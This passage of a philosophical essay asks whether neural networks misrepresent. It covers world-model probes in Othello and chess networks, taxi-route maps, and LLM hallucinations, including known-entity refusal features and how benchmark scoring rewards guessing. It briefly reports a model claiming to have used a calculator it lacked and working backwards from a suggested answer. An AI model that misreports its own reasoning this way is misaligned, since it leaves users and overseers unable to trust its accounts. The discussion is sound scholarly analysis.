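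The decisive experiment would start from an illegal move the network made by itself. Suppose it plays F2 in the position above, and the probes indicate that its activations represent an opponent's disc on E2. The researcher would then correct the state for E2 alone, as in Harding's test. If the network stops predicting F2, that is good evidence that a false state caused the mistake. If it still plays F2, then probably either the false state had no effect on the move or the probe misread the activations.

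Othello networks make plenty of mistakes to study. The one that Li and colleagues trained on championship games gave an illegal move as its top prediction 5.17 per cent of the time. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), a similar network that had to produce two moves at a time made errors in 28.1 per cent of cases. A brief search found no study that repaired naturally occurring illegal moves by correcting the network's model of the board, though one may exist. The best-known experiments all implant errors rather than remove them.

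Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 networks on lists of chess moves, using six collections of games and four training methods. The best networks chose legal moves more than 99.9 per cent of the time in ordinary games. The researchers then had each network play against programs that always moved legally but tried to make it fail. The strongest program chose the move after which the network gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. Another chose the move that made the board decoded from the network as wrong as possible.

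The second program was sometimes less effective than letting the network choose its opponent's moves, although it should have been very effective if false boards caused illegal moves. Balogh and Jelasity also checked how many of the illegal moves provoked by the second program would have been legal on the decoded board. (They describe this figure in two opposite ways, but only this one fits their conclusion.) The share was between 2 and 19 per cent in networks trained on collections of 8 million games or more, and between 26 and 58 per cent in those trained on the smallest collections.

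For the larger networks' training sets, at least four-fifths of the illegal moves therefore broke the rules even on the board that the probe decoded, so that board does not account for them, whether or not it was accurate. The remaining moves may be cases of misrepresentation, but some of the probes were wrong about more than 40 per cent of the occupied squares, and a board with that many mistakes will permit some illegal moves by chance. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of the networks the decoded board has no causal role in choosing moves.

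That conclusion may be too broad, because their probes read only the last layer. A network could use a model of the board in its middle layers and keep only traces of it in the last layer, where what matters is the next move. In the Othello network, the nonlinear probes made more than twice as many errors at the last layer as at the one before. So the results are evidence against a useful model of the board at the last layer, but the earlier layers remain to be tested.

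A network may make some illegal moves even when its model of the board is correct. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) sorts the mistakes of another chess network by type. Many were moves that the piece could normally make, but that left the player's own king under attack. In a common kind, the king was already in check and the network moved some other piece without ending the check. The move alone doesn't show whether the network had every piece on the right square but failed to apply the rule about check, or had the attacking piece on the wrong square.

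*Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) checked the factual claims in chess commentary by larger language models. Models with publicly available weights often put pieces on the wrong squares or proposed illegal moves, which the study attributes to weak internal representations of the board. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 mostly avoided these mistakes, but their longer variations became inconsistent after several moves. Giving models a tool that reported the position and checked legality removed most of the simple errors. Because the tool supplied an accurate board as text, this improvement doesn't show whether the models had previously represented the board falsely or had not represented it at all.

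### Streets that cannot exist

Vafa and colleagues looked for a map of Manhattan in networks trained on taxi routes. They took the start and end points of real rides, generated routes between them as lists of directions such as "north" or "east", and trained the networks to predict the next direction. The true map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. By the usual tests, the networks had learned it well. Nearly all the turns they predicted were possible, and a linear probe could decode the current intersection more than 90 per cent of the time. One network found the shortest path in 97 per cent of cases.

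The new test used pairs of routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination. The same directions should be possible after either route, but the networks often allowed directions after one that they ruled out after the other. On a scale where a perfect map scores 1, the networks scored between 0.05 and 0.50.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by the directions of a network trained on random walks through the city. Their algorithm kept the real intersections and used real streets wherever possible, adding a false one only when a direction made no sense otherwise. The resulting map contained streets that ran east but were labeled "northwest", and others that would need flyovers. Occasional mistakes didn't seem to explain these errors, because when they added random mistakes to correct routes at the network's error rate, the map was much closer to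 the real one.

The faults mattered in practice. When the researchers replaced 1 per cent of turns with random legal ones to simulate detours, the share of valid routes from the network trained on shortest paths fell from 99 to 69 per cent, and with 10 per cent replaced it fell to 8 per cent. The network trained on random walks still produced valid routes 97 per cent of the time when half the turns were replaced, even though its implied map was the one with the flyovers.

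The drawing can't show whether such a network has a false map of Manhattan or no map, because Vafa and colleagues made it from the network's outputs and not from its activations. Their algorithm would draw streets for any source of directions, including one that contained nothing like a map.

The pattern of mistakes is more informative. Suppose a printed map shows a bridge that isn't there. Everyone who follows the map will try to cross it, whichever direction they come from. If a network sends drivers over the bridge when they arrive from the south but not when they arrive from the west, the mistake doesn't come from a single map. By this standard, the test with pairs of routes is evidence that the network has no unified map, rather than one false map.

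Alternatively, the network might have an accurate map but misidentify its position on it, which would produce errors that depend on the route. The random errors that Vafa and colleagues added for comparison affected single turns, so they don't rule this out. In the network trained on random walks, the probe found the right intersection 99 per cent of the time, but it did so on correct routes, where the network was least likely to have its position wrong. To test this explanation, researchers could decode the intersection just before a wrong turn and check whether the turn would have been possible at the decoded intersection.

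More recent work on board games also suggests that networks may lack a single general model. Many of the chess networks that Balogh and Jelasity trained suddenly became unreliable after move 150, the length of the longest games in their training data, although the rules of chess do not change at that point. The network trained on 16 million human games initially seemed robust, but the strongest adversary's success rate against it rose from under 40 to 86 per cent when games began with 60 random moves. The adversary succeeded if the network made an illegal move or wrongly ended the game.

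Local rules and a shared board can also coexist. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) looks for single neurons in the Othello network that follow simple rules, but still describes the network as tracking the board first and using it to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues point out that the network can't work out the position by updating the previous one move by move through its layers, because it has only eight layers and a game can last 60 moves. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes succeed even on an Othello network with a single layer. So a mistake about E2 at one move might be gone at the next.

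A network can have content without having a unified map. Someone new to a city may remember to turn left at the bank and right at the church without knowing how the streets fit together. Some of these memories may be false, and two may contradict each other. Similarly, a network's state could be false about the current intersection even if the network has no unified map. An incoherent network does lack structural content, which requires a stable set of relations that match some layout, real or imaginary.

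### Using a likeness without truth or falsity

Miguel Segundo-Ortin and Daniel Hutto accept that living things can exploit structural similarities but deny that this requires content. On their view, a system can use a structure that resembles its surroundings well or badly, and succeed or fail as a result, without anything being true or false.

A door key shows why this is a serious alternative. Suppose a tenant tries to open flat 14 with the key to flat 12. The key fits one lock but is used on another, which resembles Cummins's mismatch between content and target. A locksmith could even predict which pins will stick by comparing the key with the lock, but nobody would call the key false. If the Othello board works like the key, the interventions show a bad fit and its effects, but they don't establish misrepresentation.

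The trouble with this comparison is that a better fit does not always bring more success. In the row of four squares, if the network mistakenly represents an opponent's disc on E2, it should play F2, which is illegal. If it also mistakenly represents an opponent's disc on D2, its board resembles the real one less, but the errors cancel out because, according to the table, F2 should no longer be a possible move. We can't predict this from a measure of overall similarity; we have to work out which moves would be legal if both discs were the opponent's.

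This is only a prediction so far, because Li and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues changed one square at a time. If changing both squares led the network to play C2 and F2, each state would seem to work like a switch that makes a particular move more likely, which would support the anti-representationalist's view. If it led to neither move, the states would be combining as the rules of Othello require.

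Segundo-Ortin and Hutto could still describe the second result in their own terms, by saying that the activations fit a position with two of the opponent's discs and that the network produces moves suited to that position. But this description specifies a complete position that differs from the real one, and explains the network's output by what would be legal there. A key is different because it has to touch the lock to have any effect, and nobody uses it in the lock's absence to work out how the lock would behave. The network never has contact with a board, and uses its activations in place of one. If explaining success and failure is enough for content, as Shea argues, states used like this are strong candidates for having it.

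The remaining dispute is whether the activations are supposed to match the real position, so that a mismatch makes them false. Training provides a plausible standard for squares that affect the next move, but none for a corner that has no bearing on any legal move and that no later step uses. If the probe shows the wrong disc in that corner, we can call the network's board wrong only because we expected it to show the whole board.

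## Hallucinations in language models

Language models produce falsehoods more readily than the Othello network, in which researchers struggled to find a false state that nobody had implanted. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three wrong dates: 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Engineers call such outputs *hallucinations*, meaning fluent text that is false or unsupported by its sources.

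### Why the answer counts as false

"Kalai was born on 3 July" is true if he was born on that day and false otherwise. But letters don't have truth conditions just because they look like a sentence. In an example from Hilary Putnam, an ant crawling on a beach happens to trace the words of an English sentence without claiming anything. Several philosophers have tried to explain why a model's output is different from the ant's track.

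Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, starts from Kripke's theory that names refer through chains of uses. Kripke thought that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the people they got it from. Koch assumes that language models have no intentions, but he thinks the intention serves only to keep the use of the name constant. Training does this for a model, because developers build the model to use words as they are used in its training texts.

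Wheeler (2025) replies in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* that training uses those texts only as data about which words follow which. Someone could count how often "and" occurs in philosophy books without caring what the books claim. Part of Wheeler's evidence is ChatGPT's own description of how it works, which is a weak basis for deciding whether training preserves reference. Green argues in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* that some training texts record people describing things in front of them, such as a red beach ball, and that a model without perception can't use the words in just that way. But Koch may not need the model to use words in just that way. It could be enough that the model's use of "Aristotle" depends on people's uses of the name.

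*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (Grindrod 2024) suggests two other routes. One comes from the philosopher Gareth Evans, who thought that a community maintains a body of information, some of it possibly false, about the bearer of each name. *Producers* have met the bearer and can add to the information, while *consumers* only draw on it. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", and Grindrod thinks language models are consumers of every name they use. The difficulty is that Evans also required speakers to intend to join one naming practice rather than another, since many people can share a name. Grindrod drops this requirement and mentions a proposal that later conversation can settle who a name referred to.

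The other route uses Millikan's account of language, on which people keep using a word because it does something useful for speakers and hearers. A particular use gets its meaning from this history, whatever the speaker has in mind. A model's words belong to the same history because the model learned from it. But a crude program that always picks the word that most often follows the previous one also learned from this history, so its words would seem to have meaning too. Grindrod replies that such a program is too simple to capture why people keep using a word, while a large model can. He admits that a word's function explains a model's use of it differently from a person's.

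Wheeler thinks a model's outputs can be true or false because its designers intended them to be true. A thermostat has no intentions, but its display states the temperature because somebody designed it to. But this general intention doesn't explain which person a name refers to. In one of Wheeler's examples, a bank's automatic emails to "Samuel" refer to a particular customer only because he once typed his name into a form. The designers of a language model have never heard of most of the people it names, so Wheeler's account seems to need something like Koch's chain after all.

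Green offers a simpler argument. Someone who recites a Swahili sentence about a dog, with some sense of its grammar but no idea what it means, has still produced words about a dog. Language models are also sensitive to grammar, so their words have their usual meanings, whether or not the models understand or assert anything. This is probably the least demanding of the arguments. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* rejects them all. It argues that literal meaning requires certain intentions, that models can't plausibly have them, and that deferring to other speakers can't replace them. But it accepts that people can get true beliefs, and even knowledge, from the outputs. Someone who takes this view can still say that the sentence about Kalai is false as we read it.

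A citation of a nonexistent article is a harder case than a wrong date. In *Bibliotechnism, the Novel Reference Problem, and the Attitudes of LLMs*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) defend the idea that even newly generated text can inherit its meaning from human writing, but they find it hard to reconcile with examples in which a model uses a new name for a new thing. An invented title seems to be a new name that refers to nothing. But a model that cites the article also implies that it exists, which is false on any account that gives the words their ordinary meanings.

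None of these routes requires anything inside the model to be false. A misprinted railway timetable gives the wrong time for a train, though the paper it is printed on isn't mistaken about anything. Hutto and Myin accept that public language has truth conditions, so they can agree that the model's sentence about Kalai is false while denying that any of the model's activations were false.

### Three ways to arrive at a wrong date

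Suppose the output is "3 July". The model may carry wrong information, perhaps because a web page in its training data gave that date. *Language Without Propositions* (2026) cites an analysis that found that large collections of text from before 2020 usually contained far more descriptions of Pluto as the ninth planet than as a dwarf planet. A model trained on such texts could carry the outdated claim.

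Alternatively, the model may carry no information about Kalai's birthday and guess. It outputs a day and a month because the question calls for them. If it gives each of the 365 dates the same probability, none of its states presents any date as his birthday. The program that runs the model then picks a date at random, and the resulting sentence is false even though the model has no false state about Kalai.

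The third possibility is that the model represents the correct date but outputs a different one. The prompt may favour another answer, as in Williams's example of a model that imitates someone who knows little geography.

Repeating the question helps to distinguish a guess from a stored false date. DeepSeek's three different dates for Kalai's birthday suggest guessing, since a stored date would usually come out each time. But a model that always outputs the most probable token will also repeat its guesses. A better test is to ask related questions in separate conversations. If a model that answers 3 July also gives Kalai's star sign as Cancer and says that he was born before someone born in August of the same year, its answers agree in a way that separate guesses seldom would. Researchers could then look for the state behind all three answers and try to correct it.

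*Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* reports that a small language model from Google probably contains wrong information about the Eiffel Tower. When prompted in Arabic, the model confidently predicts "Dubai" as the tower's location.

### A signal that switches off refusal

Chatbots often decline to answer questions about people they have no information on. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced part of the mechanism in the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model. They built a more readable approximation of the network and used it to work out which features affected which others. They found that features for declining to answer were active by default, and features for known names suppressed those features.

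When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model outputs "basketball" because the known-name features switch off the refusal. The refusal stays on for "Michael Batkin", an unfamiliar name. When the researchers artificially activated the known-name features, the model answered that Batkin plays chess.

The same thing seems to happen without the researchers' intervention. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. The researchers suggest that his name was familiar enough to switch off the refusal, even though the model couldn't recall any of his papers. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on a single example, and their method doesn't trace everything that happens in the network, so it may have missed part of what the model did.

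Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, tested the idea more systematically in two of Google's Gemma 2 models and reproduced their findings in Llama 3.1. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from a public database and asked the models to complete statements about them. They counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. They discarded the cases in between.

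To find the relevant features they used *sparse autoencoders*, which are small networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of them active at a time. They gave each feature a score:

s = (share of known things on which it is active) − (share of unknown things on which it is active).

A feature that is active on 90 per cent of the known things and 10 per cent of the unknown ones would score 0.8. Ferrando and colleagues picked the features with the highest scores in their worst category, so that a feature for famous basketball players wouldn't qualify. One feature they found was active on the film title "12 Angry Men", and another on the invented title "20 Angry Men".

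They then changed these features while the model processed 100 questions about unknown things. In the smaller Gemma model:

- Raising the "unknown" feature made the model decline almost every question, in all four categories.
- Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights made it decline far less often.
- Raising the "known" feature reduced refusals slightly. In one case the model had declined to say when a made-up player called Wilson Brown was born, and now it called him a professional baseball player and gave his birthday as 1 August 1994.

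For comparison, the researchers also raised ten random features by the same amount. The interventions were large, about twice the typical size of the activations at those layers, and had weaker effects in the larger Gemma model and in Llama. The experiment therefore shows that these features can control refusal, but gives less evidence of how much they do so at their normal strength.

The autoencoders came from an existing collection for the version of Gemma trained only to predict text, but their features also affected refusals in the version tuned for conversation. Tuning seems to have given an existing signal a new use. The "unknown" feature also reduced attention to the name in later parts of the network, which normally use that attention to retrieve facts about it. Both effects would be appropriate if the model had no facts to retrieve.

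### What the signal could be wrong about

Tests on recent songs suggest that the "known" and "unknown" features are about what the model has learned, not what exists. The "20 Angry Men" example would also fit an "unknown" feature that indicates that no such film exists. But Ferrando and colleagues also tried 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. Although these songs exist, the "unknown" features were still active more often on them, and the "known" features less often. Some of the titles may have appeared in the training data for other reasons.

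There is nothing mysterious about a system having a state that indicates something about the system itself, as a car does with its fuel gauge. Ferrando and colleagues call what they found a form of self-knowledge, but add that it needn't extend beyond recalling facts.

It is harder to say whether the "known" feature means that the name is familiar or that the model can recall facts about its bearer. The two usually go together. But Karpathy's name was apparently familiar when the model couldn't recall the facts, so the signal was correct on the first reading and false on the second. The same problem arose with the horse and the grass. On Neander's theory, the feature means that the name is familiar, if that is what it responds to. On Millikan's theory, the meaning depends on what the refusal mechanism needs from the signal. Switching off the refusal helps only if the model can answer, so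 the signal means that it can, and misrepresents the model's own knowledge when it can't.

Researchers could get some evidence about what the feature responds to by comparing its activity on two kinds of names. Some names, such as those of press photographers, appear very often in the training data but with few facts attached. Others are rare, but the model reliably recalls a few facts about them. If the feature is active on the photographers' names, it tracks familiarity. The philosophical disagreement would remain, since Millikan's theory allows a signal to be unreliable about what it means.

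Neither reading makes the signal responsible for whether the stored facts are true. According to the study of steering in Gemma, its interventions on entity recognition still worked where the model's Arabic information was wrong. The signal might correctly indicate that the model has an answer about the Eiffel Tower although the answer is "Dubai". The three situations therefore involve different candidates for misrepresentation:

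| What is inside the model | What could be false about Kalai | What could be false about the model |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong date | The state that carries the date | Nothing, if the signal indicates only that a date is stored |
| No date | Nothing | The signal, if it indicates that the model can answer |
| The right date, but the output is different | Nothing | Nothing; the fault is between the state and the output |

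The third row is the hardest to establish. Probes trained on a model's activations can pick out some of its false statements, but a statement's falsity could leave traces there even if the model doesn't carry the right answer.

An anti-representationalist could treat the known-name signal as a switch that flipped when it shouldn't have. That is a reasonable description if the signal only affects refusals. It is less satisfying if the signal also controls whether the network looks for facts, because we can predict both effects by assuming that the signal indicates whether there are facts to find. Two effects are only weak evidence for that assumption.

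### When guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary training and testing make errors such as wrong dates likely even when everything works as planned, whereas so far we have treated a wrong date as a sign that something went wrong.

Kalai and colleagues begin their explanation with pretraining. A model can learn spelling from relatively few examples because spelling follows patterns, but it can only memorise birthdays, which don't. They prove that, leaving aside some small corrections, the rate at which a model generates errors is at least twice the rate at which it would fail at the simpler task of telling valid statements from plausible invalid ones. One consequence is that if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, we should expect the pretrained model to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. This assumes that the model's probabilities are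 reasonably well calibrated, as pretraining tends to make them.

A model could avoid these errors by saying that it doesn't know. The second part of the explanation is that most tests discourage this, because they give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else. A guess with a chance *p* of being right scores *p* on average, while "I don't know" always scores 0. With a chance of 1 in 365, a model that guessed 1,000 birthdays would score about 2.7 points on average. Developers who want high scores therefore have a reason to prefer a model that guesses.

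Kalai and colleagues propose to announce a threshold *t* in the instructions and subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error. The average score of a guess is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t).

Multiplying the expected score by 1 − *t* gives *p* − *t*, so guessing raises the expected score only if *p* is greater than *t*. If *t* is 0.75, each error loses 3 points, and the 1,000 guesses about birthdays would lose nearly 3,000.

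OpenAI illustrated the problem with results from SimpleQA, a test of short but difficult factual questions. The first three columns of numbers give its results per 100 questions for two of its 2025 models, and the others apply different penalties to them:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score if errors cost 0 | If errors cost 1 | If errors cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 24 | −51 | −201 |
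| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 22 | −4 | −56 |

The older model wins under the usual scoring although it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers.

Published hallucination rates need similar care. AA-Omniscience, a test that the company Artificial Analysis released in November 2025, subtracts a point for each error, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5. It defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model failed to get right. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 53 questions in every 100 correctly, gave wrong answers to about 41 and declined to answer about 6. Its hallucination rate was 88 per cent, although only about 44 per cent of the answers it gave were wrong. All these models date from 2025, and their rates may be a poor guide to newer ones.

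### Whether an invented date is a malfunction

If developers select models for their scores on tests that reward guessing, a model that invents a birthday is doing what they selected it to do. It is hard to call this a malfunction in the sense of a part that has stopped doing its job. It looks more like poor design, if the developers wanted a model that admits ignorance. The argument also seems to threaten theories that derive error from training, since they appear to imply that the invented date is not an error.

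Defenders of these theories can reasonably reply that a wrong date in the output is still an error, because no wrong date ever earned a point. Guessing was rewarded only because some guesses were right, just as snapping at dark specks helped only because some of them were flies. A wrong date therefore fails to do what guesses were rewarded for, even if guessing was the best policy. An animal that flees from every rustle also follows a sensible policy that can produce many individual failures.

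The reply doesn't extend to pretraining. If nothing in the training data favours any date, a pretrained model that gives every day of the year equal probability has predicted the text as well as it could. If the program then happens to pick 3 July, the model hasn't failed at prediction. So whether producing that date counts as a failure depends on which stage of training we use as the standard, and philosophers disagree about that.

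The scoring argument is a bigger problem for the known-name signal. If abstaining never improves a model's score, training won't favour a signal that separates questions the model can answer from those it can't, at least not for the purpose of refusing. But some developers also train models to decline. Ferrando and colleagues point out that Google's report on Gemma 2 describes adding examples that encourage refusals in order to reduce hallucinations. This training gives the signal a function that it can perform badly.

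But the size of the penalty then affects what the signal is supposed to indicate. Suppose the signal switches off the refusal for a question that the model has a 60 per cent chance of getting right. This is the best choice if the penalty sets the threshold for answering at 0.5, but a mistake if the threshold is 0.75. If training fixes content, the same activation could be accurate in one model and inaccurate in another because the developers chose different penalties. Someone who finds this odd could say that the signal indicates only how likely the model is to be right, and that the threshold belongs to the mechanism that uses the signal.

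### Indifference to truth

In *ChatGPT is Bullshit*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) argue that the word "hallucination" is misleading because it suggests that the model is trying to perceive or report the world and has failed. They prefer "bullshit", which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used for speech that is indifferent to whether it is true. A liar, by contrast, has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. On their account, ChatGPT's purpose is to produce text that looks as if a person wrote it, so its outputs are at least "soft" bullshit, which doesn't require any intention to deceive. They are more cautious about calling its outputs "hard" bullshit, which involves an attempt to mislead people about what the speaker is doing.

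Their description covers true outputs as well as false ones. If the same process produces both right and wrong birthdays, with no regard for truth, then a wrong one is no special evidence about the model's states, and certainly no evidence that one of them misrepresented the date.

*Language Without Propositions* argues that the comparison between language models and bullshitters is close but imperfect. Bullshitters understand what truth is and could respect it if they wanted to, but the paper holds that a language model has no concept of truth to disregard. The model represents the meanings of tokens, but only whole sentences or propositions can be true. The paper concludes that a hallucinating model isn't mistaken about the world, and proposes adding explicit representations of simple propositions to future models.

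The paper's diagnosis, which implies that none of the three internal situations could involve a false state about Kalai, is too sweeping given the evidence on recall. In the experiments on capitals, the same change to a model's activations often produced the right city for different countries. In Gemma, whether the model answers depends partly on a signal that correlates with its ability to produce correct facts. Neither finding proves that the models represent propositions, since a mechanism can retrieve "Warsaw" for "Poland" without any state that represents Warsaw as the capital. But both findings make it harder to treat every output as equally unconstrained by facts.

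Another of Anthropic's experiments suggests that the label fits some outputs better than others. The researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answered arithmetic questions while writing out its steps. When a question required the square root of 0.64, the model worked it out from the square root of 64, as it said in its written steps. When a question required the cosine of 23,423, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the researchers found no sign of a real calculation. They called this second case bullshitting in Frankfurt's sense. In a third case, the prompt included a suggested answer, and the model worked backwards from it to find an intermediate step that would produce it. A description that applies equally to all three answers misses a difference that matters when deciding whether to trust them.

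The difference doesn't show that the model cares about truth when it calculates a square root. Hicks and colleagues can say that a process may be reliable without caring about anything, as a calculator is. But then a system that is indifferent in their sense can still have accurate or inaccurate states. We call a fuel gauge's reading false when it doesn't match the amount of fuel in the tank, even though the gauge doesn't care how much there is.

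### Answers as fiction

Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, reaches a similar conclusion by asking what a language model is a model of. He thinks a model's target depends on norms for its proper use. A map of Lisbon represents Lisbon even if someone tries to navigate Brussels with it. In his view, a language model represents a class of appropriate texts, and its makers decide what counts as appropriate. A conversation with a chatbot is a fiction about how such a conversation might go, and the outputs are props in a game of make-believe. On this account, people who take the answers as statements about the world are misusing the model, and invented facts are not a defect.

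One of Ruyant's reasons is that models process tokens, and many tokens are only parts of words. "Undesired" may become "und", "es" and "ired", none of which stands for a part of anything in the world. This reason seems weak, because a printed sentence can be about Lisbon even though its letters don't stand for anything. Ruyant also points out that developers train these models on texts and call them models of language. But developers also build them into products that answer questions, and Google's use of refusals to reduce hallucinations suggests that accuracy is among the norms its developers try to impose. Ruyant thinks companies sometimes encourage misuse, but by his own account the makers' norms help determine what the model represents.

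He also lists factual constraints among the things that can make a text appropriate. If the makers' norms exclude false answers to plain factual questions, then a model that outputs "3 July" would misrepresent which answers are appropriate, but it would not misrepresent Kalai.

Ruyant's account is more convincing when nobody treats the output as an answer. A novelist who asks for a character's birthday does not mind if the date is invented. Ruyant adds that a fictional text can become a real one when a person adopts it, for example by putting it in an email or a scientific article. If a journalist copies "3 July" into a profile of Kalai, the profile contains an ordinary false statement for which the journalist is responsible.

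## Whether the system must be able to detect its own errors

Adam Kalai could tell that DeepSeek's three dates were wrong because he knows his own birthday. The model had nothing to compare them with. Most of the errors discussed so far were also found by a person, whether a researcher, a labeller or a reader. Some philosophers think such errors can't show that a network's states have content. In their view, a state misrepresents something only if the error can matter to the system itself, not just to an observer.

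Requiring a system to be able to detect its own errors is stricter than requiring that its states could be false. A fuel gauge can give a false reading that matters to the driver when the car stops, but nothing in the gauge detects the error.

### Errors that only an observer can find

The philosopher Mark Bickhard is the main source of the stricter demand. Bickhard, in *Interaction and Representation*, calls it the criterion of *system-detectable error*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

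1. If a state represents something for a system, it must be capable of being true or false for that system.
2. It can be true or false for the system only if the system could detect that it is false.
3. On theories that base content on causes or on history, detecting an error means comparing what a state is supposed to represent with what is actually there.
4. No system can make this comparison. A frog knows nothing about how its visual cells evolved, and it has no access to the pellet except through its own states.
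5. These theories therefore describe content that exists, at best, for an observer who can study the frog, the pellet and the history together.

The fourth step resembles an old argument for scepticism, that nobody can get outside their own representations to compare them with the world. Bickhard (2009), in *The interactivist model*, allows that error detection may be rare and unreliable, but thinks that if it were impossible, no creature could learn or use its errors to guide its behaviour. Since creatures do both, a theory of content has to explain how error detection is possible.

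He also uses the example of a poison to show that some errors are only failures of function. The poison's molecules fit a receptor on a cell because they resemble the body's own transmitter molecules. The poison could not trigger the cell's response if the transmitter couldn't, but the transmitter could still trigger it if the poison couldn't. The case therefore meets Fodor's condition of asymmetric dependence, even though the cell has not made a mistake about anything.

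Bickhard's alternative bases content on what the system is ready to do next. When the frog's visual cells fire, they set up a pointer, like an address in a computer's memory, to the routine for flicking the tongue and eating. Another pointer picks out the internal state in which that routine should end. If the frog ends up in a different state, the mismatch is internal to the frog and can affect what it does next. The representation is true if the conditions for the routine to succeed hold, although the frog doesn't represent those conditions explicitly. It represents an opportunity to eat, rather than a fly.

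If we judge a state by its predictions, we have to explain what the predictions are about. Bickhard's account avoids this problem because the expected outcome is one of the system's own states, which a pointer can pick out without representing it. The content is less specific as a result. If a pellet left the frog in exactly the same state as a fly does, the outcome would match what the frog expected, so there would be no error. Bickhard accepts that such representations don't specify a unique object, and considers this a strength.

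The second step of the argument is doubtful. If Millikan is right, the frog's history makes its state false even if no one ever studies the frog and discovers the error. The argument from learning is better, because learning requires something inside the system to change when things go wrong. But that change only has to correlate with error. A rat that falls ill after eating bait can learn to avoid the bait without identifying which of its earlier states was false.

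### Comparing two indicators

A system might also detect an error before any action fails, by checking its representations against one another. Bielecka and Miłkowski, in *Representationalism and Rationality*, illustrate this with the Watt governor, a device that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. Two balls spin with the engine, rise as it speeds up and partly close a valve, which slows it down. The height of the balls carries information about the speed, but if the mechanism drifts out of adjustment, nothing in the governor responds to the inaccuracy. They conclude that the governor tracks the speed without representing it. A more advanced controller could compare two independent indicators of speed and respond when they disagree, which would make it sensitive to the indicators' accuracy as well as their physical states.

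Some invented numbers show why independence matters. Suppose each indicator is wrong 5 per cent of the time, independently of the other, and that they agree whenever both are wrong. They disagree in 9.5 per cent of cases, and when they agree, the reading is false only about 0.3 per cent of the time. Now suppose both take their readings from one faulty sensor, which causes all the errors. They always agree, so the controller never detects the 5 per cent of readings that are false.

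Gładziejewski, in *Explaining cognitive phenomena with internal representations*, compares this method with detecting failed actions. He imagines a car that steers by moving a rudder along a groove with the same shape as the track. If the groove has the wrong shape, the car bounces off the sides of the track. One version of the car counts the bounces, stops after a certain number and selects another groove. Another predicts its distance from each side, compares the prediction with readings from infrared sensors, and stops if they differ too much, so it could find out that its groove is wrong without hitting anything.

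### Salt, sugar and painted wrinkles

In *What does it mean to represent?*, Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022) simulated a small network that can detect its own errors. They start from the observation that a thing's properties don't all show at once. Salt looks white, but you have to taste it to find out that it is salty. A system that takes some white grains for salt therefore assumes that they are salty, which it hasn't yet checked and which may be false.

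The network stores "salt" as two patterns, *looking* with *white* and *tasting* with *salty*. It may infer that salt is present if at least one pattern is complete, no pattern is half complete and nothing unexpected has appeared. The units for "salt" and "sugar" keep themselves active and inhibit each other, so they compete to explain the input. Each lower unit, such as "salty", has two error units. One becomes active if the property should be present but is missing, and the other if it is present but shouldn't be.

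Suppose the input is *looking* and *white*, and the "salt" unit has won the competition. The grains are really sugar, and the next input is *tasting* and *sweet*. The pattern for tasting salt is only half complete, so one error unit signals that "salty" is missing, and another signals that "sweet" is unexpected. Together the error units inhibit the "salt" unit, so the "sugar" unit can win instead.

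Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya deny that ordinary *feed-forward* networks, in which activity passes through the layers only once, can make mistakes in this sense. If such a network classifies a young face with painted wrinkles as old, they think it has correctly indicated wrinkles, because it assumed nothing about the face that could turn out to be false. They make a similar point about a program that uses statistical inference to calculate whether it is looking at ball A or ball B. If the only difference is that ball A is red and ball B is green, "ball A" is just a label for red.

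The simulation shows that a circuit can contain both a state and the means to overturn it. But the researchers designed this circuit for the purpose, so the simulation doesn't show that training would produce one. The content is also limited to what the network can check. A substitute that looked white and tasted salty would never activate an error unit, and it would fit Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya's own description of what the "salt" unit represents, which is a white salty substance.

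### Illusions and consistent falsehoods

Bielecka and Miłkowski quote Fodor's remark that people can recover from their mistakes, whereas frogs have no way of telling flies from pellets. If he is right about frogs, and representation requires the ability to detect one's own errors, then the frog's visual cells don't represent anything, and teleosemantics loses its standard example. Bickhard can reply that a frog may register that it hasn't eaten, even if it can't tell what it snapped at.

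*Error detection is not necessary for representation* (*Mind & Language*) argues that requiring a system to be able to detect its own errors is unmotivated, and too strong because it excludes representations that theorists use to explain visual illusions. For example, the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal after you have measured them. If the visual system can't detect this mistake, the requirement implies that it doesn't represent the lengths, even though a false representation of them would explain why the lines look unequal. A defender could reply that the whole person detects the error by using a ruler. But then a fuel gauge would also meet the requirement if we counted the driver as part of the system.

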